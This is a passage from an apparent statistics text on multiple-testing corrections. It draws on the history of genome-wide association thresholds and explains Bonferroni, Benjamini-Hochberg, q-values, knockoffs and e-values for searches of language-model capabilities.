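Candidate-gene researchers also expected their biological reasoning to raise the odds that an association was real. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) argue in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* that a significance level of 0.05 makes sense only if the prior odds are between evens and about 10 to 1 against. For depression, the reasoning seems to have added nothing measurable, since the 18 candidate genes as a set were no more strongly associated with it than the rest of the genome. If so, choosing genes by theory was not much better than choosing them at random, and 0.05 was much too lenient.

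Flexible analysis made false positives more likely still. When the direct link between 5-HTTLPR and depression failed to replicate, researchers turned to the idea that the short version matters only for people under stress. The 2003 paper reporting this had more than 8,000 citations by 2018, but a preregistered analysis of 38,802 people later failed to support it. Other researchers moved on to different variants in the same genes. Border and colleagues ran 40 tests on each of 16 variants, and 12 of the variants had at least one p-value below 0.05. If the tests were independent and no effect was real, the expected number would be about 14. A researcher studying one of those 12 variants, and free to choose the outcome and circumstances, could have written a positive paper about it.

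Selective publication then hid null results. In the review of 103 studies, 96% of the reports of a new association were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate one. Even with every hypothesis right and 80% power in every study, only 80% of the reports should have been significant. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the effects were real.

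Finally, researchers used loose criteria for replication. *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association* (NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies, 2007) gives the example of the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia. A study of Irish families reported the association, and other European studies "confirmed" it, but they linked different versions of the gene to the disease. Several variants in one gene may matter, but a rule that accepts an association with any of them is easy to satisfy by chance. If a gene contains ten independent variants and none has any effect, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 40%. When Border and colleagues looked for the most-studied variant in DTNBP1, they found that none dominated the literature.

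### Deriving the genome-wide threshold

In a GWAS, researchers test as many variants as they can instead of guessing which ones matter. This became affordable around 2005, when companies began to sell chips that read hundreds of thousands of SNPs at once. The chips don't have to read all 10 million, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. With a million well-chosen SNPs, adjacent ones have a correlation above 0.95, according to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, so the variants between them add little information. The paper also reports that more than 80% of GWAS associations lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome, where researchers choosing genes by their function would seldom have looked.

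Testing everything makes the multiple-comparisons problem explicit. Setting the family-wise error rate for m independent tests to 0.05 gives

α ≈ 0.05 / m,

and for a million tests

α = 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The difficult part is justifying the figure of a million independent tests. According to Dudbridge and Gusnanto, the International HapMap Consortium, which mapped common variation in several populations, studied ten regions of the genome very densely. It estimated that testing the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 letters was equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome contains 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests and a threshold slightly above 5 × 10⁻⁸. From the same consortium's data, Pe’er, Yelensky, Altshuler and colleagues (2008) estimated a million independent tests for people of European descent and two million for Africans, whose neighbouring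 variants are less strongly correlated. A study in an African population therefore strictly needs a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto made their own estimate by assigning people to groups at random, so that any association they found would be false. They took the genetic data of 2,989 people from the control groups of the Wellcome Trust consortium, labelled a random half of them "cases", and tested about 359,000 variants for differences between the halves. They repeated this 10,000 times and recorded the smallest p-value each time. It fell below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 5% of the repetitions. Dividing 0.05 by about 228,000 gives the same threshold, so the 359,000 variants were equivalent to about 228,000 independent tests. They then thinned out the variants to see how this effective number grew with density, and extrapolated to a chip that covers every common variant. This gave about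 693,000 tests and a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3 to 8.9 × 10⁻⁸.

The 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold predates all of these estimates. In 1996, Risch and Merikangas assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each and a separate test for each of a variant's two versions, which also comes to a million tests. Humans have far fewer genes than that, so the conventional threshold was first derived from a wrong gene count.

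A researcher with the chip that Dudbridge and Gusnanto used could hold the family-wise error rate at 5% with the looser threshold of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, but they advise against it and give an extreme example. Suppose someone tests one randomly chosen SNP for association with a trait and gets p = 0.05. With only one test, there is nothing to correct for, so the result counts as a discovery by the usual rules. But if only one common variant in 100,000 affects the trait, testing a single variant doesn't make it more likely to be one of them. Even with 80% power, the odds against the association would still be more than 6,000 to 1. The divisor therefore has to reflect the whole genome from which the tested variants come. A finding's significance then doesn't depend on which chip the laboratory bought, and a researcher who statistically infers millions of untyped variants needs no stricter threshold,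 since those variants mostly duplicate information already counted.

A capability search cannot borrow this method, because nobody has an estimate of how many distinct behaviours a language model has.

### The prior-odds argument

The Wellcome Trust consortium reached a threshold without counting tests at all. Its members argued that what matters is how likely a true association is at any given place in the genome. They assumed about a million independent regions and about ten detectable genes per disease, which makes the prior odds roughly 1 to 100,000. They also assumed an average power of 50%, and they wanted a reported association to be ten times as likely to be true as false. The odds formula then gives the level:

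(1 / 100,000) × (0.5 / α) = 10, so α = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

With a tenth of the power, or a significance threshold ten times as lenient, a significant result would be as likely to be false as true. *The genetic aspects of multiple sclerosis* reports that the consortium used similar reasoning to recommend at least 2,000 cases for a complex disease. The consortium admitted that its prior odds could be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction, so the final odds that a significant result was true could be anywhere between 1:1 and 100:1.

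The consortium's study covered seven diseases, with about 2,000 patients for each and 3,000 shared controls. The main analysis produced 21 associations. When Dudbridge and Gusnanto wrote, 10 of the first 11 replication attempts had succeeded, which matched the 10 to 1 odds the consortium had aimed for. Eleven attempts are too few to confirm the calculation, because they are compatible with a true success rate from 59% to nearly 100%. But Bayarri and colleagues report that virtually all of the 21 associations have since replicated.

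Dudbridge and Gusnanto point out that geneticists regarded the study as a triumph even though it may have failed by the strictest classical standard. If the one finding that failed the retest was a false positive, the study had made a family-wise error, and about 9% of the retested findings were false. Geneticists seem to have cared about the odds that a reported association was true, and to have accepted one error in eleven.

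### What counts as replication

A significance threshold doesn't stop researchers from counting a loosely matching result as a replication. In 2007 the NCI-NHGRI working group, convened by two US government institutes, set out what a second study must do to confirm a first. It should test the same trait, defined the same way, and the same variant or one so closely correlated with it that the two are nearly interchangeable. It should find an effect in the same direction, using independent data and a sample large enough to detect an effect of the size originally reported.

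Each requirement removes a way of succeeding by luck. Requiring the same variant would have disqualified the supposed confirmations of DTNBP1. Requiring the same trait prevents researchers from redefining the disease until something becomes significant, a practice the working group identified as a major problem. Requiring the same direction halves the chance of a lucky success, from 5% to 2.5%. An adequate sample matters most when the replication fails, because a failure in a small study is weak evidence that the original finding was false.

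The working group did allow for real differences between populations. Variants that are usually inherited together in Europeans may not be in West Africans, so a marker that works in one group can fail in another even though the gene matters in both. For example, the gene TCF7L2 affects the risk of type 2 diabetes in several populations, but not every variant that marks it in Europeans does so in West Africans or East Asians. Researchers who use this explanation must show that the correlations between variants differ and that the difference accounts for both results. Otherwise, the working group says, an association with a different variant is not a replication.

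It also asked journals to seek out good follow-up studies of the scans they publish, perhaps within three to nine months, and to publish well-powered negative results. It cited *The American Journal of Human Genetics* as a model, which had published a collection of reports that failed to confirm an early genome-wide study of Parkinson's disease. It said authors should disclose any earlier replication attempts they know of, including unsuccessful ones.

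### Larger samples and open results

Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁸ makes it a million times as strict but requires only about five times as many people. For a given effect, the necessary sample is proportional to the square of the sum of two normal quantiles, one for the level and one for the power. With 80% power, this square is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.8 at a level of 0.05 and (5.45 + 0.84)² = 39.6 at 5 × 10⁻⁸. For the strongest depression variant, the necessary sample rises from 34,100 people to about 172,000.

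No single hospital can recruit 172,000 people. *The Architecture of Risk for Type 2 Diabetes* describes how the threshold led research groups to pool their samples in international consortia. Bayarri and colleagues mention studies of height, obesity, schizophrenia and educational attainment with more than 100,000 participants each. According to the working group, pooling also helped because several independent studies usually cover more varied populations than one large study, so an association that appears in all of them is more likely to hold elsewhere.

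Pooling also made it harder to publish selectively, because a group that contributes results for every variant on a chip cannot leave out the disappointing ones. The working group recommended that authors publish results for all the variants they tested at each stage and deposit data in dbGaP, a then-new public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. Anyone could download the summary data, but researchers needed permission to see individual records. Readers with the full results can check whether a reported variant stands out from the rest, and other groups can look up their own findings without running a new study. Border and colleagues used summary results from the GWAS of depression in this way for their main-effect tests.

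*Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argued in 2008 that genome-wide results, like the candidate-gene results before them, would be very hard to replicate, even in powerful, well-designed studies. The argument has some merit when the second study is small relative to the effect. Border and colleagues had a median power of 14% for the 16 GWAS associations they retested, which is why most did not replicate.

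Findings from larger samples replicate much more often. *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* (2021) covers 6,289 variants that had passed the 5 × 10⁻⁸ significance threshold in earlier studies of nine traits, and 85% replicated. The rate was at least 89% for seven of the traits, including blood pressure and body mass index, but only 56% for asthma and 53% for eczema. Many of the variants are close together on the genome, so there are far fewer than 6,289 independent successes.

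Some apparent replication failures are also near misses. *Novel Parkinson’s Disease Genetic Risk Factors Within and Across European Populations* confirmed 66 of 78 regions from an earlier study at the 5 × 10⁻⁸ significance threshold, and most of those that missed this threshold passed a looser one. For the earlier study's 90 variants, the old and new effect sizes had a correlation of 0.97. If the two analyses shared some patients, as successive meta-analyses often do, that overlap would explain part of this agreement.

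### Which changes did the work

A calculation helps separate the effect of the threshold from that of the sample size. Suppose there are a million independent variants, of which ten have real associations, all with the same effect size. A large study has 80% power to detect each real association at a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a small study has a hundredth as many people.

| Study | Level | Real associations found | False associations found |
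|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Small | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | almost none | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.05 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Large, plus one equally large replication in the same direction | 0.05 each time | 10 | 1,250 |
| Large | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 0.05 |

Geneticists needed both the strict threshold and the larger samples. The threshold screens out most false associations, but with small samples it would also have screened out almost all the real ones. Larger samples made the real associations strong enough statistically to pass. Without the strict threshold, geneticists could not have distinguished them from the many false associations that would also have been reported.

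Replication can screen out chance errors, as a strict threshold does. In the table, one replication at the usual level leaves 1,250 false associations, a second would leave about 31, and a third fewer than one. Repeating the study takes more resources than setting a stricter level in the first one. But a second study can also expose errors that a small p-value does not rule out, such as misread DNA or differences in ancestry between patients and controls.

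The historical evidence mostly agrees with the calculation. The old candidates failed because of sample size, not because of the strict threshold, as some defenders of candidate genes argued. Border and colleagues used a threshold about 60,000 times as lenient as 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the candidates still failed. The exact threshold mattered less than its rough size. Of the Wellcome Trust consortium's 21 associations, 18 would also have passed a threshold six times as strict (8 × 10⁻⁸). The consortium also followed up only those regions where several neighbouring variants supported the same association, which Dudbridge and Gusnanto suggest may have removed some false positives that passed the threshold.

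It is much harder to isolate the effect of the replication criteria or of open data, because researchers adopted them alongside everything else. The closest comparison group is the candidate-gene research that continued after 2007 under the old habits. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review of whether particular variants change how exercise affects depression, describes studies that, like earlier ones, have tended to report large effects from modest samples, with several outcomes to choose from. Time and better laboratory equipment evidently did not fix the problem on their own. But these studies lack the large samples, the strict threshold and the replication rules all at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of the three.

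### What the threshold missed, and which candidates held up

The strict threshold also rejected real associations. The Wellcome Trust consortium's study could properly test 12 associations that earlier work had firmly established, and five of them did not pass 5 × 10⁻⁷. One of the five was between type 2 diabetes and a variant in PPARG, a gene whose protein is the target of a class of diabetes drugs. The NCI-NHGRI working group lists this association as reliably reproduced, but its p-value in the consortium's data was 0.0013. The pass rate of seven out of 12 is close to the 50% power that the consortium had assumed. Power was probably lower for undiscovered associations, since earlier researchers would have found the strongest ones first.

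Another 58 signals fell just short, with p-values between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. With about 228,000 independent tests for each of seven diseases, chance would produce around 15 signals in that range, or up to 30 because the consortium ran two kinds of test. So perhaps half or more of the 58 were real, but nobody could tell which without more data.

A different error rate would have admitted some of them. *Improving Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies with Weighted False Discovery Rate Control* reanalysed the consortium's data on type 1 diabetes. A significance threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of variants gave five associated regions, and holding the false discovery rate at 5% gave 12. The 5% applies to individual variants, many of which are neighbours in the same region, so the share of false findings among the seven extra regions could be higher.

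A minority of the candidate genes were right. *Genetics in psychiatry* lists some of the most consistent findings, among them APOE in Alzheimer's disease, the insulin gene in type 1 diabetes, CCR5 in HIV infection and F5 in deep vein thrombosis. These tend to have large effects. In the GWAS papers up to 2008, the candidate associations that reached a p-value of 10⁻⁷ for a disease or other yes-or-no trait had a median odds ratio of 2.91, compared with 1.30 for associations that the same papers discovered. Small studies could find an effect that large with roughly a hundred people. The genome-wide method had its first well-known success in 2005, also with a large effect, when it identified a variant for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, from only 96 patients and 50 controls.

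The successful candidates also had stronger prior support than a theory about brain chemistry. Excluding two unusually complicated regions of the genome, 32 candidate associations reached a p-value of 10⁻⁷. For 16 of them, doctors already knew that rare mutations in the same gene cause the same or a related condition. For others, studies of affected families had already linked that part of the genome to the condition, or the trait was the blood level of the protein that the gene makes. Only one of the 32 had no such support.

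## Controlling the false discovery rate over a fixed list of candidates

Once a capability search has stopped and every candidate has a p-value, the tester knows how many tests to correct for, as the geneticists did. The tester then has to choose a cutoff, and the standard procedures for choosing one need only a few lines of arithmetic. They assume that the list includes every candidate the searcher tested, even the discarded ones.

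### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α:

1. Count the candidates, m.
2. Divide α by m.
3. Accept every candidate whose p-value is at most α/m.

Accepting a candidate here means rejecting its null hypothesis and reporting a discovery. Each candidate that is not real has at most an α/m chance of being accepted, and there are at most m such candidates, so the chance of accepting any of them is at most α. This bound holds regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

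The procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg proposed keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them p₁ to pₘ.
2. Give each one its own limit, iq/m, where i is its rank.
3. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Accept the first k candidates, or none if no p-value is within its limit.

Suppose a search ends with ten candidates, and the tester sets both α and q to 0.05.

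| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

The tester would accept five candidates with no correction, two with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. Step 3 depends on the last p-value within its limit, even if an earlier one exceeds its own. For example, if the third p-value were 0.018, it would exceed its limit of 0.015, but the tester would still accept that candidate because the fourth p-value is within its limit.

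The result depends on counting every candidate tested. If the searcher had tested 30 candidates and dropped 20 with large p-values to leave these ten, the limits would be a third as large, and either procedure would accept only the first candidate.

The two procedures differ more on longer lists. In the earlier novel-summary example, with 50 real behaviours among 1,000 candidates, Bonferroni requires at least 13 long summaries out of 20 and finds about 7 of the 50. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% usually requires at least 11, the stricter of the two thresholds tried earlier, and finds about 21. At 10% it usually requires at least 10 and finds about 29, with an average of 2.5 false discoveries. The tester doesn't need to know how many candidates are real, because the procedure adapts its cutoff to the number of small p-values in the data.

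The number of trials per task also limits what a correction can accept. If a search tests 1,330 four-option tasks with five independent trials each, a perfect score has a p-value of 1/1,024 against guessing. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/1,330, or about 1 in 27,000, so no task could pass. Benjamini-Hochberg could accept the perfect scores only if there were at least 26 of them. With eight trials per task, a perfect score would pass the Bonferroni limit.

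The Bonferroni correction still suits a short list where one error would spoil the conclusion, such as a ranking of models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed at the 0.05 level, but only three still differed after a Bonferroni correction, so an uncorrected ranking would have included two differences that the data could not support.

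The choice between the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures can change a study's main finding. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two heart-attack treatments that made 15 comparisons. The original researchers had reported lower mortality based on a p-value of 0.0095, the fourth smallest of the 15. That is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.013 for the fourth-smallest p-value.

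### Why the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works

If the tester accepts every p-value up to some cutoff t, the expected number of false discoveries is at most mt. Dividing this bound by R, the number of candidates accepted, gives mt/R, a cautious estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure accepts as many candidates as possible while keeping this estimate at or below q. In the list of ten, a cutoff of 0.019 accepts four candidates and gives an estimate of 10 × 0.019/4 = 0.0475, which is within q. Raising the cutoff to 0.03 adds a fifth candidate but increases the estimate to 10 × 0.03/5 = 0.06, which exceeds q.

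That argument leaves a gap, because the tester picks the cutoff after seeing the p-values. A short proof in Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, closes it for independent tests. Take one candidate that is not real and pretend that its p-value is zero. The procedure would then accept some number of candidates, k, which depends only on the other p-values. Now restore the real p-value. The tester accepts this candidate exactly when its p-value is at most kq/m, which has a probability of at most kq/m. If that happens, it makes up 1/k of the accepted list. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore at most

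(kq/m) × (1/k) = q/m.

The k cancels, so it doesn't matter how many other candidates pass. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ candidates that are not real gives

FDR ≤ (m₀/m) × q ≤ q.

This result also holds for tests that count successes, whose p-values are discrete, and for null hypotheses that cover a range, such as "at most 20% of summaries are long". In both cases, the true false discovery rate can be lower than the bound but not higher.

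### Overlapping candidates

Candidates from one search overlap heavily, so independence is the assumption they are most likely to break. If "solves riddles" and "solves logic puzzles" are both true, their overlap does no harm, because the proof puts no condition on how the p-values of real candidates relate to each other. But if the searcher scored both on the same responses, a lucky batch would improve both results even if neither candidate were real. Testing each candidate on its own fresh queries removes most of this dependence.

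Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR even without independence, provided the test statistics have a kind of positive dependence. Under this condition, a stronger result for a candidate that is not real never makes strong results for the others less likely. Formally, let X be the vector of all test statistics, Xᵢ the statistic of a candidate that is not real, and D any set of outcomes that X stays in when results get stronger. Then P(X ∈ D | Xᵢ = x) must not fall as x rises. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if every candidate that is not real has a correlation of zero or more with all the others. Shared responses will usually produce such correlations.

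However, the results for some overlapping candidates are negatively correlated. Suppose a searcher sorts one pool of responses into medical, legal and financial questions, and tests whether the target model hedges more in each category than in the other two. If the medical answers happen to contain more hedging by chance, the medical result gets stronger and the other two get weaker, so the condition fails. Two-sided tests, which look for a difference in either direction, are also a problem, because Benjamini and Yekutieli could prove the result for them only under much narrower conditions. The procedure may still control the FDR in such cases. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite simulations in which it did so for comparisons between every pair of group averages, where the condition also fails.

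For testers who want a guarantee under any dependence at all, they offer a correction. It replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

The divisor is 2.9 for ten candidates and 7.5 for 1,000. On the list of ten, the corrected procedure accepts only the first candidate, one fewer than Bonferroni, which is also valid under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. The corrected limit exceeds Bonferroni's only at ranks larger than the divisor, so on a list of 1,000 candidates it helps only if there are at least eight discoveries. In the novel-summary example, it would usually give the same cutoff as Bonferroni, and the tester would miss about two-thirds of the real behaviours that the uncorrected Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds. That is a large loss in exchange for protection against patterns of dependence that one-sided tests on separate queries should rarely produce.

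Positive dependence causes a different problem, which the guarantee does not cover. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* describes the extreme case, a list of equivalent, true null hypotheses that all rest on the same test. If a searcher words one false candidate in fifty ways and scores them all on the same responses, the tester will accept none of them 95% of the time and all fifty 5% of the time. The FDR is exactly 5%, but when the tester does accept them, the result is fifty false findings that seem to support each other.

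Real data behave similarly. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the group labels in biological datasets, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance, and then applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. With about 65 substances measured in urine, about 96% of the shuffled datasets gave no findings, but in some of the others as many as 85% of the substances appeared to differ. In larger datasets with up to 10,000 correlated measurements, the false findings sometimes reached 20% of everything tested. When tests share data, a long list of discoveries is therefore weak evidence that any of them are real. Kanduri and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on shuffled data to see how long a list chance can produce, and they consider the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction a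 reasonable compromise when tests are strongly correlated.

Duplicates of a real finding can also make the FDR misleading. Suppose a searcher words one real behaviour in 40 ways, and all 40 pass. An FDR of 5% then allows about two false discoveries, since two is under 5% of 42 entries. But once a reader merges the duplicates, two of the three remaining findings are false. To avoid this, the tester should merge candidates that mean the same thing before looking at any p-values.

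### Storey's estimate and the q-value

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the FDR at or below q × π₀, where π₀ = m₀/m is the share of null hypotheses that are true, so it is stricter than necessary when many candidates are real. If half of them are real, a tester who sets q to 5% gets an FDR of at most 2.5%. A tester who could estimate π₀ could relax the cutoff accordingly.

The statistician John Storey's estimate relies on the shape of the p-values. When a null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas real effects mostly give small p-values. Large p-values therefore come mainly from candidates that are not real. For some dividing point λ, the estimate is

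π₀ ≈ (number of p-values above λ) / [m(1 − λ)].

If a tester retests 100 findings and 20 of the p-values exceed 0.5, then about 20 more true null hypotheses should have p-values below 0.5, so the estimated false discovery rate (FDR) is 40%. Madras and colleagues use this reasoning in their preferred FDR estimates for the five search methods.

The estimate tends to be too high when some real effects are weak, because those also give large p-values. It can also be too high when a claim is the opposite of the truth. The image model that a searcher expected to fail on intricate patterns succeeded 99 times out of 100, so a one-sided test of the claim would give a p-value close to 1. With λ at 0.5, each such p-value counts as two true null hypotheses. This may partly explain why self-report did worse on image tasks by Storey's estimate than by the 0.05 cutoff.

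Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, developed the method for biologists who were testing thousands of things at once and expected a good number of them to be real. One of their datasets, which the software manual *Package 'qvalue'* describes, compares the activity of 3,170 genes in two types of breast cancer, using only 15 samples. Biologists in that position wanted a measure for each gene that took the whole list into account. The q-value of a candidate is the lowest estimated FDR at which the tester would still accept it:

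q-value = the smallest value of π₀mt / (number of p-values ≤ t), over all cutoffs t that include the candidate.

In the list of ten, setting λ to 0.2 gives π₀ = 5/(10 × 0.8) = 0.625. The fifth candidate then has a q-value of 0.625 × 10 × 0.03/5 = 0.0375, so a tester using a 5% threshold would accept all five. But ten p-values are far too few to estimate π₀ reliably. If the five large ones all exceeded 0.5, setting λ to 0.5 would give π₀ = 1, and the fifth candidate would fail again. The method suits lists of hundreds or thousands, and the tester should fix λ in advance.

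### The probability that one finding is false

An FDR of 5% means that if the tester repeated the procedure many times, an average of 5% of the findings in each list would be false. It doesn't mean that each finding has a 5% chance of being false. Findings near the cutoff are much more likely to be false than those far beyond it, which lower the average.

The local false discovery rate is the probability that one particular candidate is not real, given its result. If f₀ is the distribution of results for candidates that are not real, and f is the distribution for all candidates, then

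local FDR = π₀ × f₀(result) / f(result).

In the novel-summary example everything in this formula is known, so it is possible to compare the two rates.

| Long summaries out of 20 | False share of candidates with at least this many | Probability that a candidate with exactly this many is false |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41% | 78% |
| 9 | 20% | 47% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% |
| 11 | 3% | 5% |
| 12 | 1% | 1% |

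A tester who accepts every candidate that scores 10 or higher gets a list that is 8% false, but a candidate that scored exactly 10 has an 18% chance of being false. *MultipleTesting.com*, which describes a correction tool for life scientists, recommends the local rate for anyone who plans to follow up a single gene, and warns that it is hard to estimate precisely. The tester has to estimate f from the list, which may have only a few candidates near the cutoff.

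The distinction matters in a capability search because readers rarely consider the list as a whole. Suppose a search reports 100 findings, of which 95 are ordinary skills and five are surprising. If all five surprising findings are false and the rest are true, only 5% of the list is false. Lu and colleagues' searcher selected surprising findings for its report. A tester who intends to publicise only such findings should decide what counts as surprising before seeing the results, then correct for multiple tests within that group.

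### Knockoffs

The procedures so far need a valid p-value for each candidate. The knockoff method doesn't. It adds noise features that are as likely to be selected as irrelevant real features, then counts how many of them are selected. The method applies when there is one outcome and many features that might predict it, such as properties of a prompt that might predict an overconfident answer.

1. A program makes a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, but the program makes them without looking at the outcome, so they carry no signal of their own.
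2. The researcher fits one predictive model to the originals and copies together.
3. For each feature, the researcher subtracts the size of the copy's weight from the size of the original's weight, and calls the difference W.
4. The researcher selects the features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

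If a feature carries no signal, the feature and its copy are interchangeable in the model, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore roughly estimates how many of the large positive values are noise. The features can depend on one another in any way, as long as the copies reproduce that dependence.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used knockoffs to study a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, so for almost anything a researcher looks for, some features will seem to track it.

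The study used Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and a dictionary of 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features and used 4,096 sentences from film reviews to test which features helped predict whether a sentence was positive or negative. With a target FDR of 10%, the procedure selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had an equally large negative W.

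Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not, but some of the 75% may have missed the cutoff because the test lacked the power to detect them. Each comparison also measures what a feature adds to the other 511, so two features that carry the same information could both miss the cutoff. The 10% target applies to the average over repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false discoveries, contrary to what the paper suggests.

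The guarantee is also doubtful here. The program drew the copies from a normal distribution, but a sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on many inputs. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, so a normally distributed copy of it would look quite different. When originals and copies differ in shape, W may no longer be equally likely to take either sign for a feature without signal. The study also used a single random seed and measured the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, on the sentences used to fit it. A simple check would have been to shuffle the positive and negative labels and count how many features still passed. The study shows that researchers can apply knockoffs to a model's features, but its count of 129 is provisional.

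### Testing thousands of concepts in text

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, also takes candidates from a sparse autoencoder, but uses them to find differences between two sets of texts. Each feature becomes a yes-or-no question about whether a concept appears in a text. Other researchers had already trained the autoencoder on other data, so the list of concepts is complete before the analysis begins.

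Many of these concepts overlap in ways that nobody can specify beforehand. Carlson therefore rejects methods that assume independence or positive dependence, and instead controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries, P(V ≥ k). Setting k to 1 gives the family-wise error rate, and a larger k allows a more lenient cutoff. To set the first cutoff for k = 5, a program multiplies all of a text's deviations from the average by the same random number, drawing a new number for each text. It then recalculates the test statistics for all the concepts and records the fifth largest. After many repetitions, it sets the cutoff at the value that the fifth largest exceeds only 5% of the time. Because each text's deviations are multiplied by the same number, the cutoff accounts for the correlations between concepts.

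In one application, Carlson reanalysed a survey experiment on inflation. Some households read an account in which an expert blamed inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic, and the next day they explained inflation in their own words. Carlson tested 5,420 concepts on 758 answers.

| Error controlled at 5% | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| Any false discovery, Bonferroni | 97 |
| Any false discovery, using the correlations | 106 |
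| Five or more false discoveries, using the correlations | 162 |

Accounting for the correlations added nine discoveries, and tolerating up to four errors added another 56. Four errors would be about 2% of the 162 discoveries, and the chance of more than four is limited to 5%, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on an average. But the same tolerance is much looser on a short list. In a second experiment, where households read news articles of their choice, the method found 3 concepts with k = 1 and 17 with k = 5, and four errors would be nearly a quarter of those 17. Carlson advises choosing k in advance and checking it by assigning the texts to groups at random, since the mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples and small k.

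The third application compares work emails that professionals wrote with and without access to ChatGPT. It produced 128 discoveries from 138 emails, but three of them concern the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", so there are fewer than 128 distinct differences. The concepts start without names, so a language model reads examples of each and writes a description. Carlson tests each description by asking another model to use it alone to predict which held-back texts contain the concept. He highlights only descriptions that give more than 75% accuracy. Without this test, a discovery could be statistically sound but wrongly described.

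## Controlling the rate when the search keeps adding candidates

Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg start from a finished list of p-values. A searcher that reads its results as it goes uses them to decide what to test next, how many queries to spend on each candidate and when to stop proposing new ones. Any of these choices can push the error rate above its limit, even if someone records every test.

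Suppose a tester checks a candidate's p-value after each batch of queries and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. A candidate that is not real then has about a 14% chance of passing with five equal batches and about a 19% chance with ten.

Letting the results determine the number of candidates causes a similar problem. Suppose a searcher runs Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% after every new candidate and stops at the first acceptance. If no candidate is real, the first has a 10% chance of passing, the second has a 5% chance because its p-value threshold is half as large, and so on. The searcher has at least a 31% chance of accepting something within 20 candidates. The false discovery rate (FDR) is therefore at least three times its target, even though every p-value and the candidate count at stopping are correct.

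Choosing the next candidate causes a problem when the searcher scores it on the same responses that suggested it, because chance results that prompted the idea then count as evidence for it. Scoring the candidate on responses to fresh queries solves this problem but not the other two.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Statisticians have a measure of evidence that allows for continued testing. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or worse, so the gambler ends with $1 or less on average. An e-value is the amount the gambler ends with. It is never negative, its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and therefore

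P(E ≥ 1/α, if the null hypothesis is true) ≤ α.

Turning $1 into $20, for example, happens at most 5% of the time by luck.

A tester who already has a p-value can convert it with the formula

E = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester fixes in advance. This gives a valid e-value because the formula averages exactly 1 when p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

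| p-value | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 317 |

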